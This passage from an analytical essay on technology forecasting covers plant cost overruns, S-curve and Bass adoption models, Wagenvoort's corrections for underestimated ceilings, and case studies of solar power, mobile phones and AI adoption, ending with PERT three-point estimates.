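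The evidence from process plants concerns costs rather than dates. Merrow and his co-authors found that the earliest estimates averaged 49% of a plant's final cost, and that the last ones, made when engineering was nearly complete, averaged 93%. The estimates also became much more consistent, as about two-thirds of the earliest would normally fall between 27% and 72% of the final cost, and two-thirds of the last between 85% and 101%. Most of the error depended on how far a plant's technology departed from that of earlier plants, how well its owners had defined the project, and how complex it was. Bad weather, strikes and unexpected inflation were not the main causes.

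More than half of the plants missed their production goals in the second six months after start-up. An adoption forecast that starts from a pioneer factory's opening date therefore needs to allow for a period of low output, when buyers may want more than the factory can make.

The latest GAO assessment suggests that organisations find it hard to act on these findings. In 2018 the Pentagon began using a fast track meant to deliver prototypes or usable equipment within five years. Of the 40 programmes that had entered it by 2025, 18 started with immature technology, some at TRL 3 or 4. Eight of those 18 are still on the track, and the technology in seven of them remains immature. The programme to give the B-52 bomber new engines now expects to take 14 years from its start on the fast track to its first usable capability. The F-15EX fighter entered with its critical technologies at TRL 7 or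 higher and reached full-rate production within five years.

The F-15EX is also an updated version of an aircraft flying since the 1970s, so it was an easier project in several ways. A low TRL often goes with an ambitious goal, a new supply chain and an inexperienced team, and we cannot tell from these studies how much of the delay each causes. A forecaster can use TRL as a warning without knowing this, but an organisation that hopes to speed up a project by raising its TRL needs to know it.

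All these records end when a product is delivered to a customer who had already ordered it, or when a plant starts operating. At that point the battery would still have to complete the last of its three stages. Under the earlier assumptions, that stage has a 25% chance of failing, and if it succeeds, the 80% range for its duration is about 1.4 to 11 years.

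## What can early adoption figures reveal about the rest of the curve?

Once a product has been on sale for a few years, forecasters can fit an S-curve to its adoption figures and read off the date when the curve crosses their threshold for mass adoption. Early figures give a fair idea of how fast adoption is growing, but almost no information about the level at which it will stop.

### Two formulas for the S-curve

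The most widely used S-curve is the logistic curve, which the Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst introduced in 1838 to describe population growth. It gives the level of adoption Y at time t as

Y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where L is the ceiling, k is the growth rate and t₀ is the turning point. At any moment adoption is growing at a rate of k × (1 − Y/L). While almost nobody has the product, this is close to k. With k at 0.3, adoption multiplies by about 1.35 a year and doubles every 2.3 years. Growth has slowed to 0.27 by the time adoption reaches a tenth of the ceiling, and to 0.15 at half the ceiling. That halfway mark is the turning point.

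The logistic curve cannot explain where the first users come from, because growth is zero when adoption is zero. The Bass model, which the American marketing researcher Frank Bass published in 1969, adds a second force:

new adopters per year = (p + q × N/M) × (M − N)

Here N is the number of people who have adopted so far and M is the number who eventually will. The coefficient p represents innovation, or adoption prompted by advertising or the media, and q represents imitation, or adoption prompted by people who already have the product. If p is zero, the formula gives a logistic curve with growth rate q.

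Suppose p is 0.02 and q is 0.28. At launch, future buyers adopt at a rate of 2% a year, all because of innovation. Once 10% of them have the product, imitation adds 2.8 percentage points, so the remaining 90% adopt at 4.8% a year. Suppose a second product has the same p but a q of 0.1. After two years, 5.2% of the first product's eventual buyers have it, compared with 4.3% of the second's. After ten years the figures are 56% and 28%. Sales in the first two years come mostly from innovation, so they are a poor guide to how strongly people will imitate each other later.

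Economists also disagree about why adoption follows an S-curve. Geroski's *Models of Technology Diffusion* surveys the two leading explanations. In the "epidemic" model, people adopt as they learn about the technology, and that information spreads from users to non-users. In the "probit" model, people adopt at different times because they differ, for example in how much they would pay. If price is the obstacle, price cuts bring in people who would otherwise never have bought, so the ceiling on adoption can rise after a forecaster has estimated it.

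The formulas also fit some measures of adoption better than others. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* finds that technologies do not follow a logistic curve when the measure includes how intensively people use them as well as how many people have them.

### Two futures with the same past

Two products, each owned by 2% of households today, could both follow logistic curves with a growth rate of 0.3 but have different ceilings, one at 100% of households and the other at 25%.

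| Years from today | Share owning the product, ceiling 100% | Share owning the product, ceiling 25% |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.45% | 0.48% |
| −3 | 0.82% | 0.85% |
| 0 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 8.4% | 7.0% |
| 10 | 29% | 16% |
| 13 | 50% | 20% |
| 20 | 89% | 24% |

Over the past five years, the two products' shares have never differed by more than about 5% of their value. The product with the 100% ceiling will reach 20% of households in about 8 years and 50% in 13. The product with the 25% ceiling will take about 13 years to reach 20% and will never reach 50%.

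Five years ago, the gap in adoption between these products was about 0.02 percentage points, too small to detect in an ordinary survey. In a survey of 5,000 households, chance alone would typically have moved the result by 0.1 points, over four times the gap.

The algebra shows what the early data do contain. Long before the turning point, the logistic formula is almost the same as

Y(t) ≈ L × e^(−k × t₀) × e^(k × t)

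which is plain exponential growth. A forecaster can estimate k from how steeply adoption rises, and can estimate L × e^(−k × t₀) as a single number from its level. But many combinations of ceiling and turning point give that same number. With a growth rate of 0.3, doubling the ceiling and moving the turning point 2.3 years later leaves the early curve practically unchanged.

### Fitting a curve too early

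Wagenvoort tested how badly this affects forecasts by simulating 10,000 adoption histories whose true curves he knew. Each had 50 yearly observations, a growth rate of 0.3, and enough random noise to move a typical early observation by about 10%. He then fitted a logistic curve to each history, using a method that assumed the right formula and kind of noise.

When the histories stopped at 5% of the true ceiling, the median estimate of the ceiling was 0.4 times the true one, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.2 to 0.55 times. The median fit put the turning point 7 years ahead, when it was really 10 years ahead. The two errors are linked, because a technology at 5% of its true ceiling is at 12.5% of a ceiling 0.4 times as high, and so appears much closer to halfway. The estimates of the growth rate were about right.

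For a product now in 4% of households that will eventually reach 80%, the median fit would give a ceiling of 32%. The forecaster would conclude that the product will never reach half of all households, but it would do so in about 11 or 12 years.

The ceiling is hard to estimate from early figures because it has barely begun to affect them. At 5% of its ceiling, a logistic curve is only 5% below exponential growth. The random noise in the simulations was about twice as large, so a few years of low figures could easily look like the start of levelling off.

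Another common method, nonlinear least squares, picks the curve with the smallest sum of squared distances from the raw figures. Its median estimate was better, at 0.7 of the true ceiling, but the middle half of its estimates ran from 0.2 to 20 times the true value. A forecaster who averaged many such fits would greatly overestimate the ceiling, because a few extremely high estimates would dominate the average.

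The low bias lasted until the data covered 30 to 40% of the climb to the ceiling. It also appeared with a different S-curve and with other kinds of noise, and Wagenvoort concludes that it is a fundamental property of fitting S-curves to incomplete data. That seems too strong, because when he made the noise proportional to adoption, the estimates were nearly unbiased at the original noise level, and he had to raise the noise to about 25% to produce a comparable bias. Uncertainty about the ceiling is unavoidable, but the size of the typical underestimate depends on the noise and the fitting method, so dividing every early estimate by 0.4 would not be a reliable correction.

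Wagenvoort credits Van den Bulte and Lilien with showing in 1997 that S-curve models give systematically biased estimates when researchers have data for only part of the curve. He measures how the bias shrinks as more of the curve becomes visible, and proposes a correction.

Glavackij, Percia David and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond S-curves*, found similar trouble in real data. They compared S-curve forecasts of the number of research papers on various technologies with forecasts from ARIMA, a standard statistical method that extrapolates a series from its own recent values. The two were about equally accurate for most technologies, but for a small minority of emerging ones, the S-curve's average percentage error was about a hundred times larger. Counts of papers are only a distant proxy for adoption, but the result fits the simulations. Glavackij and colleagues also point out that an S-curve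 becomes reliable once it has plenty of data, but by then most of the growth is over and the forecast is much less useful.

### A statistical version of Amara's law

Roy Amara, an American futurist, is known for saying that people overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Wagenvoort argues that early curve fits produce this pattern even without hype or pessimism from the forecaster. The fits tend to put the growth rate slightly too high and the ceiling far too low.

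Suppose a product is in 5% of households, with a true growth rate of 0.3 and a true ceiling of 100%. A forecaster estimates a growth rate of 0.35 and a ceiling of 40%. For the first three years, the forecast is too high by at most about 2% of the true share. After ten years, the forecast is 33% when the true share is 51%, and after fifteen years it is 39% when the true share is 83%.

This explains the second half of Amara's law well but the first half poorly. An excess of 2% is far too small to account for executives' promises about driverless cars, and most people who overestimate a technology have never fitted a curve. The planning fallacy and sellers' incentives explain short-run optimism much better. The two errors can also occur together. A company may announce a launch date years too early while analysts, working from the first sales, predict a ceiling much too low.

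### Correcting the fit

Wagenvoort's correction relies on the growth rate and the amount of noise being easier to estimate than the ceiling. It has four steps:

1. Fit a logistic curve to the real data, and note the growth rate, the noise and the apparent distance to the turning point.
2. Simulate many artificial technologies with the same growth rate and noise but a known ceiling. Cut their histories off at various points and fit a curve to each.
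3. Find the cut-off at which the artificial technologies appear to be as far from their turning point as the real one does, and calculate what fraction of the true ceiling their fits find on average.
4. Divide the real estimate by that fraction, then estimate the growth rate and turning point again using the corrected ceiling.

If fits to the simulated data give 0.4 of the true ceiling, dividing a real estimate of 32% by 0.4 corrects it to 80%. In simulations where adoption had reached 5% of the ceiling, the median corrected estimate was close to the true value, but the estimates still varied widely, with the middle half running from about 0.6 to 1.25 times the true value.

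The correction also works only if the forecaster knows what kind of noise the data contain. With twice as much noise, the median corrected estimate for technologies at 1 to 5% of their true ceiling was still only 30 to 80% of that ceiling. Wagenvoort had 15 yearly observations of electric cars' share of new sales, and estimated their noise at about four times the level in the main simulations. He presents the resulting forecast, about 70% of world sales by 2030, as an illustration of the method.

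The 70% figure for 2030 already looks too high. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% that passes through 20% in 2024 and 70% in 2030 would give about 27% in 2025 and 34% in 2026. The IEA counted 25% for 2025 and expects 29% for 2026. Raising a forecast because such forecasts are usually too low can easily overshoot.

### Borrowing from 120 older technologies

A forecaster can also use the record of other technologies to fill in what the early data leave out. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) compare 120 mature technologies and find that their curves have very similar shapes after adjusting for differences in ceiling, speed and date. A single formula explains 93% of the variation.

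The formula is the Bertalanffy-Richards curve, which biologists developed to describe the growth of animals. It adds a shape parameter, β, to the logistic curve:

Y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−βk(t − t₀)))^(1/β)

When β is 1, this is the logistic curve. Wagenvoort and colleagues set β to 2/3 for every technology, so adoption grows fastest at about 46% of the ceiling instead of 50%. Adoption therefore takes somewhat longer to level off than to get going.

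The forecasts use Bayesian statistics, which starts with a range of plausible values for each parameter, called a prior, and revises it as data come in. The prior for the ceiling allows any value above the present level of adoption and peaks at 36 times that level. A computer then draws 10,000 combinations of ceiling, growth rate, turning point and noise, favouring those that fit both the data and the prior, and simulates a possible future from each. The median of these futures is the point forecast, and their spread shows how uncertain it is. The combinations can include both low and high ceilings, so the forecaster does not have to choose one.

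#### How accurate were the forecasts?

The researchers tested the method by cutting off each technology's history at 5% of its ceiling, making a forecast, and comparing it with what happened next. Only 68 of the 120 technologies had the necessary five observations by that point. The researchers repeated the test from 10%, 25% and 50% of the ceiling, and with two other curves.

Wagenvoort and colleagues report that the forecasts are typically accurate to within a factor of two, even from a 5% start and decades ahead. The detailed results in Wagenvoort's thesis are less impressive. They give errors as natural logarithms, and the thesis appears to treat an error of 1 as 100%, or a factor of two, when it is a factor of 2.7. Converted into factors, the median errors from a 5% start are:

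| When the technology had reached | Bertalanffy-Richards | Logistic | Gompertz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of its ceiling | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| 70% | 2.7 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| 100% | 2.4 | 2.6 | 3.2 |

The error was larger than this for half of the technologies. But forecasts that start from 10% of the ceiling come within a factor of about two, averaged over the rest of the curve, and those that start from 50% come within a factor of about 1.4.

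For someone who needs a date, an error in the forecast level of adoption matters less than the error in timing it implies. Suppose a technology has reached half its ceiling and the forecast for that year was 2.8 times too low. On a logistic curve with the correct ceiling, the forecast puts adoption at that level about five years too late if the growth rate is 0.3 a year, and about 15 years too late if it is 0.1.

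Some of the apparent accuracy may come from a lucky choice of prior. Forecasts of the final level were more accurate from a 5% start than from 10% or 25%, although more data should help. Wagenvoort suspects that the wide prior for the ceiling is the cause. At a 5% start, the true ceiling is 20 times the present level, which is not far from the prior's peak of 36 times. At a 25% start, it is only 4 times the present level. We should expect this pattern if the early data cannot determine the ceiling, because the forecast then depends mostly on the prior.

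The tests leave out failed technologies. The researchers also chose β after looking at all 120 complete histories, which gave the method a little information that a forecaster at the time would not have had.

#### Why the choice of curve matters

The Gompertz curve, introduced in 1825 to describe human mortality, is a popular alternative to the logistic. Its turning point comes at about 37% of the ceiling, and its percentage growth rate falls from the start, with no early period of exponential growth. A forecaster who uses it therefore assumes that a young technology's percentage growth is already falling.

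From a 5% start, the typical Gompertz forecast was about 53% of the level adoption actually reached, compared with 93% for Bertalanffy-Richards and 98% for logistic. From a 10% start, the Gompertz forecasts were still about 28% too low. They had the smallest average errors from later starts, but Wagenvoort attributes this to their tendency to forecast too low, which cancelled some of the noise.

The Gompertz curve had seemed promising earlier in the project, when Farmer, one of the co-authors, reported in a seminar that it explained more than half of the variation among 47 technologies at the point of fastest growth. The later work gives a reason to be wary of such results, because averaging the growth of many technologies that spread at different speeds can produce something that looks like a Gompertz curve even if no individual technology follows one.

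The Bass model also did poorly, with forecasts that were much too low. Wagenvoort fixed the ratio of imitation to innovation at 14 and did not adjust the prior to suit the model, so this was not an entirely fair test. Still, picking any of these curves because it fits the past well is a large risk, since all of them can fit the same early data and then diverge.

#### Why the ranges had to be wider

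The spread of the simulated futures was also too narrow. If the forecasts were calibrated, 90% of real outcomes would fall below the 90th percentile, and likewise for other percentiles. In the forecasts that started from 5% adoption, the largest gap between the expected and actual share of outcomes below a given percentile was 30 percentage points. Most of the surprises were technologies that spread further than the upper end of the forecast range.

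The researchers therefore widened the ranges, the upper half more than the lower. For example, if the median forecast is 20 million users and the range runs from 10 to 40 million, the adjusted range for a technology at about 5% of its ceiling runs from about 8 to 76 million, and the median stays at 20 million. This reduced the largest gap to 14 points, a big improvement, but the ranges were still noticeably miscalibrated. The result was almost the same when Wagenvoort calculated the adjustment for each technology from the other 119, so no single technology was responsible for the result.

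Stretching the ranges corrects for the ways real technologies depart from the formula. In tests on artificial technologies that followed the formula exactly, the ranges needed hardly any stretching. Even the stretched ranges cannot account for a change with no parallel in the data, such as the end of the American tax credits for electric cars.

Solar power today could be anywhere between 0.3% and 14% of its eventual ceiling, according to this method. A range this wide can still accurately reflect the uncertainty.

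### Dates that don't depend much on the ceiling

Not knowing the ceiling does less harm to some forecasts than to others. Return to the product that 2% of households own, growing at a rate of 0.3, and consider four possible ceilings:

| Ceiling | Years to 10% of households | Years to 20% | Years to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.6 | 8.4 | 13.0 |
| 50% | 6.0 | 9.2 | never |
| 25% | 6.8 | 12.8 | never |
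| 15% | 8.5 | never | never |

If mass adoption means 20% of households, changing the ceiling from 50% to 100% shifts the forecast by less than a year. An error in the growth rate matters more. With a ceiling of 100%, the product reaches 20% in about 10 years at a growth rate of 0.25, and in about 7 years at 0.35. The ceiling becomes decisive only when it could be near or below 20%.

The forecaster can therefore ask the narrower question of whether the ceiling could plausibly be as low as 25%. Sales figures will not settle this for years, but other evidence might. For electric cars, that evidence could include how many households have somewhere to charge one and how many could afford one at the price carmakers expect to reach.

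The forecaster can then include the answers in the forecast as probabilities. If the forecaster considers the four ceilings equally likely, the product has a 75% chance of ever reaching 20% of households, and the median date is about 9 years away. It has only a 25% chance of ever reaching 50%, so that threshold has no median date. The early sales figures are the same in every row.

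## When have cautious forecasts been too slow?

Adding years to every forecast would have produced bad predictions for solar power and mobile phones, which spread far faster than most experts thought possible, though it would have worked well for driverless taxis and green hydrogen. Both cautious and optimistic forecasters have been wrong about AI, because its abilities improved sooner than many experts expected while firms have been slow to reorganise around it.

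### Solar power

Forecasts of solar power were too low for about two decades. Creutzig (2017), in *Why solar keeps being underestimated*, found that the IEA expected capacity to grow by 16 to 32% a year between 1998 and 2010, when it actually grew by an average of 38%. Over a decade, capacity multiplies by almost six at 19% a year and by 25 at 38%. Forecasts by Greenpeace, a campaign group with good reason to be optimistic about solar, were also too low.

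The IEA also repeated the mistake. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes a well-known chart by the energy analyst Auke Hoekstra that plots the agency's yearly projections against the actual figures. Each year the IEA raised its starting point to match the latest installations, then projected that installations would stay at about that level.

Commercial analysts did little better. PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* quotes forecasts issued in 2019 by two research firms, BloombergNEF and Wood Mackenzie. The table compares them with IEA figures from the Breakthrough Institute's *Solar Power* and from a pv magazine article by Lopez, Keiner and Breyer, who reviewed the 1993 to 2022 editions of the IEA's *World Energy Outlook*.

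| Forecast or scenario | Figure given | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| IEA, 2010: total capacity in 2030 | 294 GW | The world passed it more than ten years early |
| Wood Mackenzie, 2019: highest yearly additions up to 2024 | 120 to 125 GW | 593 GW in 2024 |
| BloombergNEF, 2019: additions in 2021 | 124 to 157 GW | 160 to 209 GW, by its own later estimate |
| IEA net-zero scenario, 2022: highest yearly additions up to 2050 | 657 GW, in 2040 | 593 GW by 2024 |

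The IEA was accurate or too optimistic about some things. Lopez and co-authors found that its projections of total energy demand were largely accurate. Its 2021 scenario for reaching net-zero emissions had solar growing too slowly and access to electricity expanding too quickly. According to RMI's *Five Takeaways from the Latest Global Energy Analysis*, in 2025 the world roughly reached the pace for solar and batteries that the scenario set for 2030, but more than 700 million people still had no electricity.

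Pielke points out in *Hits and Misses* that IEA scenarios are not predictions, although they have to be plausible to be useful. The agency's Current Policies Scenario, for example, counts only policies already in place, so it will usually be too low if governments go on to do more. This is a fair defence of some of the figures. But Creutzig notes that climate modellers often use the IEA's scenarios to calibrate their own, and the agency has also argued directly that rapid growth was unlikely to last.

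Around the start of 2019, the IEA's *Is exponential growth of solar PV the obvious conclusion?* questioned whether solar power would keep growing exponentially. The world had added 97 GW of solar in 2017, and the market had been growing by 27% a year. At that pace, yearly additions would pass 2,100 GW in 2030, more than six times the capacity of all the power stations built in 2015. The policy goals of China, India, Japan, the United States and the European Union required a combined total of only about 70 GW a year, or about 120 GW if their governments did more about climate change and air pollution. The IEA also expected solar power to lose value as it spread, because all the panels in a region produce most of their power at the same time of day.

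The extrapolation that the IEA warned against, 27% annual growth from 97 GW in 2017, gives additions of about 200 GW in 2020 and 656 GW in 2025. The world actually added roughly 135 GW in 2020 and 634 GW in 2025, so the extrapolation was almost 50% too high after three years but less than 4% too high after eight. China alone added more than 380 GW in 2025, over three times what the IEA had expected from all five markets under the stronger policies.

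The same line gives 834 GW for 2026, which will be far too high. Øvrebø (2026), in *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft*, reports that the IEA expects 547 GW, the first fall in more than a decade. BloombergNEF was still forecasting 649 GW in August and cut this to 556 GW in November. The main cause is a Chinese reform that makes solar and wind producers sell their power on the open market, at much lower prices than before. BloombergNEF also sees several large markets reaching saturation, with more hours in which operators must switch panels off to protect the grid. The IEA had correctly identified one of the things that would slow solar down, but yearly additions grew more than sixfold before the slowdown came.

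Some of the IEA's critics may now be too optimistic. Lopez and co-authors expected yearly solar additions to reach 1,000 GW between 2025 and 2030, and thought they might reach 3,000 GW during the 2030s. The IEA now forecasts 632 GW for 2030 and BloombergNEF 658 GW. *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026) gives the agency's total for 2026 to 2031, which is about 600 GW a year. In 2025, pv magazine reported that additions in the agency's Current Policies Scenario averaged 540 GW a year to 2035. That is close to what the IEA expects for 2026, so a flat projection may be right for at least one year after being wrong for so long.

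### Solar and wind in 2050

In 2024 solar supplied 1.9 petawatt-hours (PWh), or 1.9 trillion kilowatt-hours, of useful energy, which is the energy that remains after losses, for example as heat in a room or motion in a car. Wagenvoort's forecasting method combines a technology's own growth with the record of 120 older ones. Its median forecast for solar in 2050 is about 80 PWh a year, roughly all the useful energy the world consumes today, with a 90% chance that the outcome falls between 13 and 470 PWh.

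Wagenvoort compared his estimates with 1,837 scenarios from the latest assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science. In the typical scenario, solar supplies 7.7 PWh in 2050, which is a tenth of Wagenvoort's median and below the bottom of his range.

The median is much less reliable than the finding that the scenarios are too low, because solar's growth up to 2024 had not slowed enough to reveal its ceiling. When Wagenvoort started from a sceptical assumption, with a most likely ceiling of six times today's level, the median fell to about 63 PWh. When he allowed for 2% yearly growth in energy demand and started from a lower ceiling, it was about 60 PWh. But all three estimates use the same growth data, which end before the fall in 2026.

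IEA PVPS's *Trends in PV Applications 2026* (2026), from a research programme linked to the agency, puts the world's solar capacity at 2.96 terawatts (TW), or 2,960 GW, at the end of 2025. If annual additions stay at their 2025 level of 650 GW until 2050 and no panels wear out, the world will have about 19 TW. By Wagenvoort's conversion factors, that would supply about 22 PWh of useful energy, nearly three times the typical IPCC scenario but about a quarter of Wagenvoort's median. To reach 80 PWh, the world would have to add an average of about 2,600 GW a year, four times the 2025 figure.

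The same method gives a cautious forecast for wind. Wagenvoort's median rises from just over 2 PWh in 2024 to about 5 PWh in 2050, with a 90% range of 4 to 17 PWh. The median is about the same as the typical IPCC scenario in 2040 and well below it in 2050. Because wind's growth has begun to slow, the method puts wind at about 43% of its ceiling, compared with about 2% for solar. Someone who thinks climate modellers are too pessimistic about renewables in general would have raised both forecasts, while a forecaster who followed past data would have raised solar and lowered wind.

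### Mobile phones

The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko agrees that technology forecasts are generally far too optimistic, but in *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* he lists some major exceptions. Railways, cars, computers and mobile phones all spread more widely than people expected, and sometimes surprised even their inventors. He attributes these errors to the difficulty of predicting what people will want to do with a new device.

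The best-known example is a forecast that the United States would have only 900,000 mobile phone subscribers by 2000. The real number was 109 million. In the popular version, which WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility* repeats, the consultancy McKinsey gave this forecast to the telephone company AT&T in 1980.

The story is hard to trace to a primary source, and its details vary. WINLAB's *McCaw/AT&T History* says that Craig McCaw, who ran a cable television company, found the figure in 1981 in a document AT&T had filed with the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator. It doesn't mention McKinsey or reproduce the filing. Sisodia, writing about a decade after the forecast, credits Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm. *When McKinsey told AT&T that smart phones were a small market*, in the newsletter So What?, says McKinsey's task was to forecast the world market. AT&T probably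 published a figure of 900,000 for the United States, since two of these accounts trace it to the company, but McKinsey's part is much less certain.

Motorola, which had developed the first handheld mobile phone, projected 207,399 phones in ten major American markets by 2000. Time's *In 1980, Motorola Had No Idea Where the Phone Market Would Be* found the forecast in the November 1980 issue of the magazine *Electronic Business*. It is unclear whether the figure meant subscribers or sales. Even if those ten markets had only a tenth of the country's 109 million users, Motorola's figure was more than 50 times too low.

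RCR Wireless reports that American networks reached a million subscribers less than four years after the first commercial launch in October 1983, so the country passed AT&T's figure of 900,000 about 13 years early. Time magazine suggests that forecasters in 1980 did not foresee how far mass production would lower prices, or that the government would break up AT&T and so increase competition.

Forecasters had no sales record to extrapolate in 1980, but they did by 1993, when there were about 13 million subscribers. Sisodia gives growth rates of 32% for 1992 and 46% for 1993. Growth at those rates would have produced between 91 and 184 million subscribers in 2000, and the actual number was 109 million. A cautious analyst might have wrongly taken the slower growth in 1992 as a sign that adoption was levelling off.

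McCaw drew the opposite conclusion from the AT&T figures. He used them to persuade bankers to lend him money, and bought licences to run mobile networks when they cost about $4.50 per resident of the area. By 1989 he was paying $350 per resident. In 1993 AT&T agreed to buy his company for $11.5 billion.

### What AI systems can do

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, held a tournament with 169 participants. Some were specialists in the subjects of the questions, and others were "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate predictions. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to the results AI systems achieved:

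| AI result by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions on many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Events with a 2.3% chance sometimes happen, so a single low figure would be weak evidence that participants were too cautious. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence. But progress in language models contributed to all four, so they are not independent errors, and neither were the executives' promises about driverless cars.

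The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected green hydrogen to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes a year and specialists expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million.

Superforecasters expected slower progress than specialists on both AI and climate technology. Their caution made them more accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture and less accurate about AI. Across all the short-term questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. A general preference for later dates would have improved some of these forecasts and worsened others, and a forecaster in 2022 would have needed other evidence to tell which.

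Two simple methods, assuming no change and extrapolating the current trend, did better than individual participants. The median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but there was no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation. The Institute explains that many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, which suits these simple methods. The results are therefore less informative about technologies that are changing quickly.

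A later study found a similar error in a different field. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) asked 46 biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters about AI and the risk of epidemics. Most of the experts thought AI would not reach one critical threshold until 2030, but it had already done so in early 2025.

The next group of tournament questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%. These forecasts date from 2022, before any of the results in the table, so both should probably be higher now.

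### How quickly people put AI to use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will spread slowly. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption. A model can improve in months, but firms have to work out what to use it for, retrain staff, change their procedures and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the main economic effects to take decades. They compare AI to electricity, which did little for factory productivity until owners redesigned their buildings and production lines around it.

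Sam Altman has moved some way towards this view. In August 2026 he admitted to the podcaster David Senra that the industry had been too ambitious on timelines, TechSpot reports. He said people keep buying from the same companies and using their tools in the same way, and he welcomed this because it would make the transition smoother. Senra recalled that people kept renting films from Blockbuster after Netflix began delivering DVDs to their homes.

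The admission carries some weight because the head of an AI company has little to gain from saying that customers are slow to adopt AI. His explanation is more convenient for him, since he attributes the delay to habit. Firms may also hold back because the systems make mistakes, or because checking the output takes as long as doing the work. Better models could speed up adoption considerably if reliability is the obstacle, but they may make little difference if habit is.

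The comparison with electricity has a weak point. Factory owners had to rebuild to benefit from electric motors, but a firm might hand a whole task to a sufficiently capable AI system without reorganising, as it would to a contractor. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that firms also take years to trust contractors with important work, and that someone must still be responsible for the result. Who is right depends on how many tasks a firm can separate cleanly from the rest of its work.

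About half of American adults already use chatbots, so private use has not been slow. The case for slow diffusion is much stronger for firms than for individuals.

### What do the fast cases have in common?

Some technologies may spread faster than forecasters expect because they come in small units that factories can mass-produce, keep getting cheaper, run on devices people already own, or need little new infrastructure or official permission. None of these features is a reliable sign of fast adoption by itself.

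Small units can help a technology spread, but there are exceptions. Solar panels are small and identical, so manufacturers get a lot of practice making them, and a buyer can start with a few. Hydrogen plants are large and customised, and most have been late. But combined-cycle gas power stations are also large, and they spread faster after their first sale than any other technology Gross and colleagues followed. LED bulbs are small and fit existing lamps, yet they were still rare in British homes after 14 years on sale.

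Creutzig reports that the price of solar panels fell by about 23% each time the world's capacity doubled, so a tenfold increase in capacity cuts the price by about 58%. Kizhakedath (2026) reports, using International Renewable Energy Agency figures, that solar installation costs have fallen 88% since 2010. Creutzig adds that German and Californian policies, and households willing to pay extra for green power, helped create the early demand that brought costs down.

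Adoption can slow even while costs fall, as it did with onshore wind. In 2017 onshore wind power cost about $75 a megawatt-hour, some 30% less than power from large solar plants, and the cost was still falling. But according to the IEA, yearly additions fell for the second year in a row, to 44 GW from a record 65 GW in 2015. Solar may be repeating this, since its costs fell again in 2025 and its additions are now expected to fall too. Buyers weigh the cost against what they will earn, and the price of midday power can fall faster than the price of panels.

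Chatbots had the advantage of running on devices people already owned, but mobile phones also spread much faster than expected, even though every subscriber needed a new device. Firms use the same AI models on computers they already have, yet they take a long time to change how they work. The more important difference may be that one person can start using a chatbot without anyone else's agreement, while a firm has to coordinate many people.

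Mobile networks needed masts and government licences. American Heritage's *Cell Phone Revolution* traces the idea to a company memo that Donald Ring wrote in December 1947, when most mobile systems could serve no more than 250 subscribers. He proposed dividing a city into small cells, each with its own antenna. Commercial service began in the United States 36 years later. A prediction in 1950 that mobile phones would soon be common would have been wrong for decades, but by 1983 it would have been too cautious to assume that progress would stay slow.

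After the launch, companies could build their networks one city at a time and spread the cost of each mast across many customers. RCR Wireless reports about 60,000 cell sites when there were some 60 million subscribers, or roughly a thousand per site. A hydrogen plant lacks these advantages if it depends on a pipeline that is useless until the whole route is complete.

A technology that needs no permission or infrastructure can also spread slowly, as virtual reality headsets did. Odlyzko says people may simply not want a new device.

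Even a technology that spreads quickly may take a long time to replace an older one. Both supporters and opponents of the railway expected it to do away with the horse, according to Odlyzko. Instead, people needed more horses to carry goods to and from the stations, and the number in Britain kept growing until 1905. Solar contributed most to the growth of the world's energy supply in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources*. But Creutzig warns that fossil fuels could coexist with renewable energy for decades unless governments act to remove them.

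## How do forecasters correct an optimistic timeline?

Cautious forecasts were right about green hydrogen but wrong about solar power, so a forecaster who suspects that a date is too early still has to work out how far to move it. Some methods base the adjustment on the planner's own range of guesses, while others use the record of similar cases or the technology's past trend.

### Three-point estimates

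Project managers often ask how long a job will take if all goes well, how long it will most likely take, and how long it will take if everything goes badly. They then combine the three answers:

estimate = (best + 4 × most likely + worst) / 6

The formula comes from PERT, a planning method that the US Navy developed in the 1950s for its Polaris missile programme. Planners usually take the standard deviation to be a sixth of the gap between the best and worst estimates.

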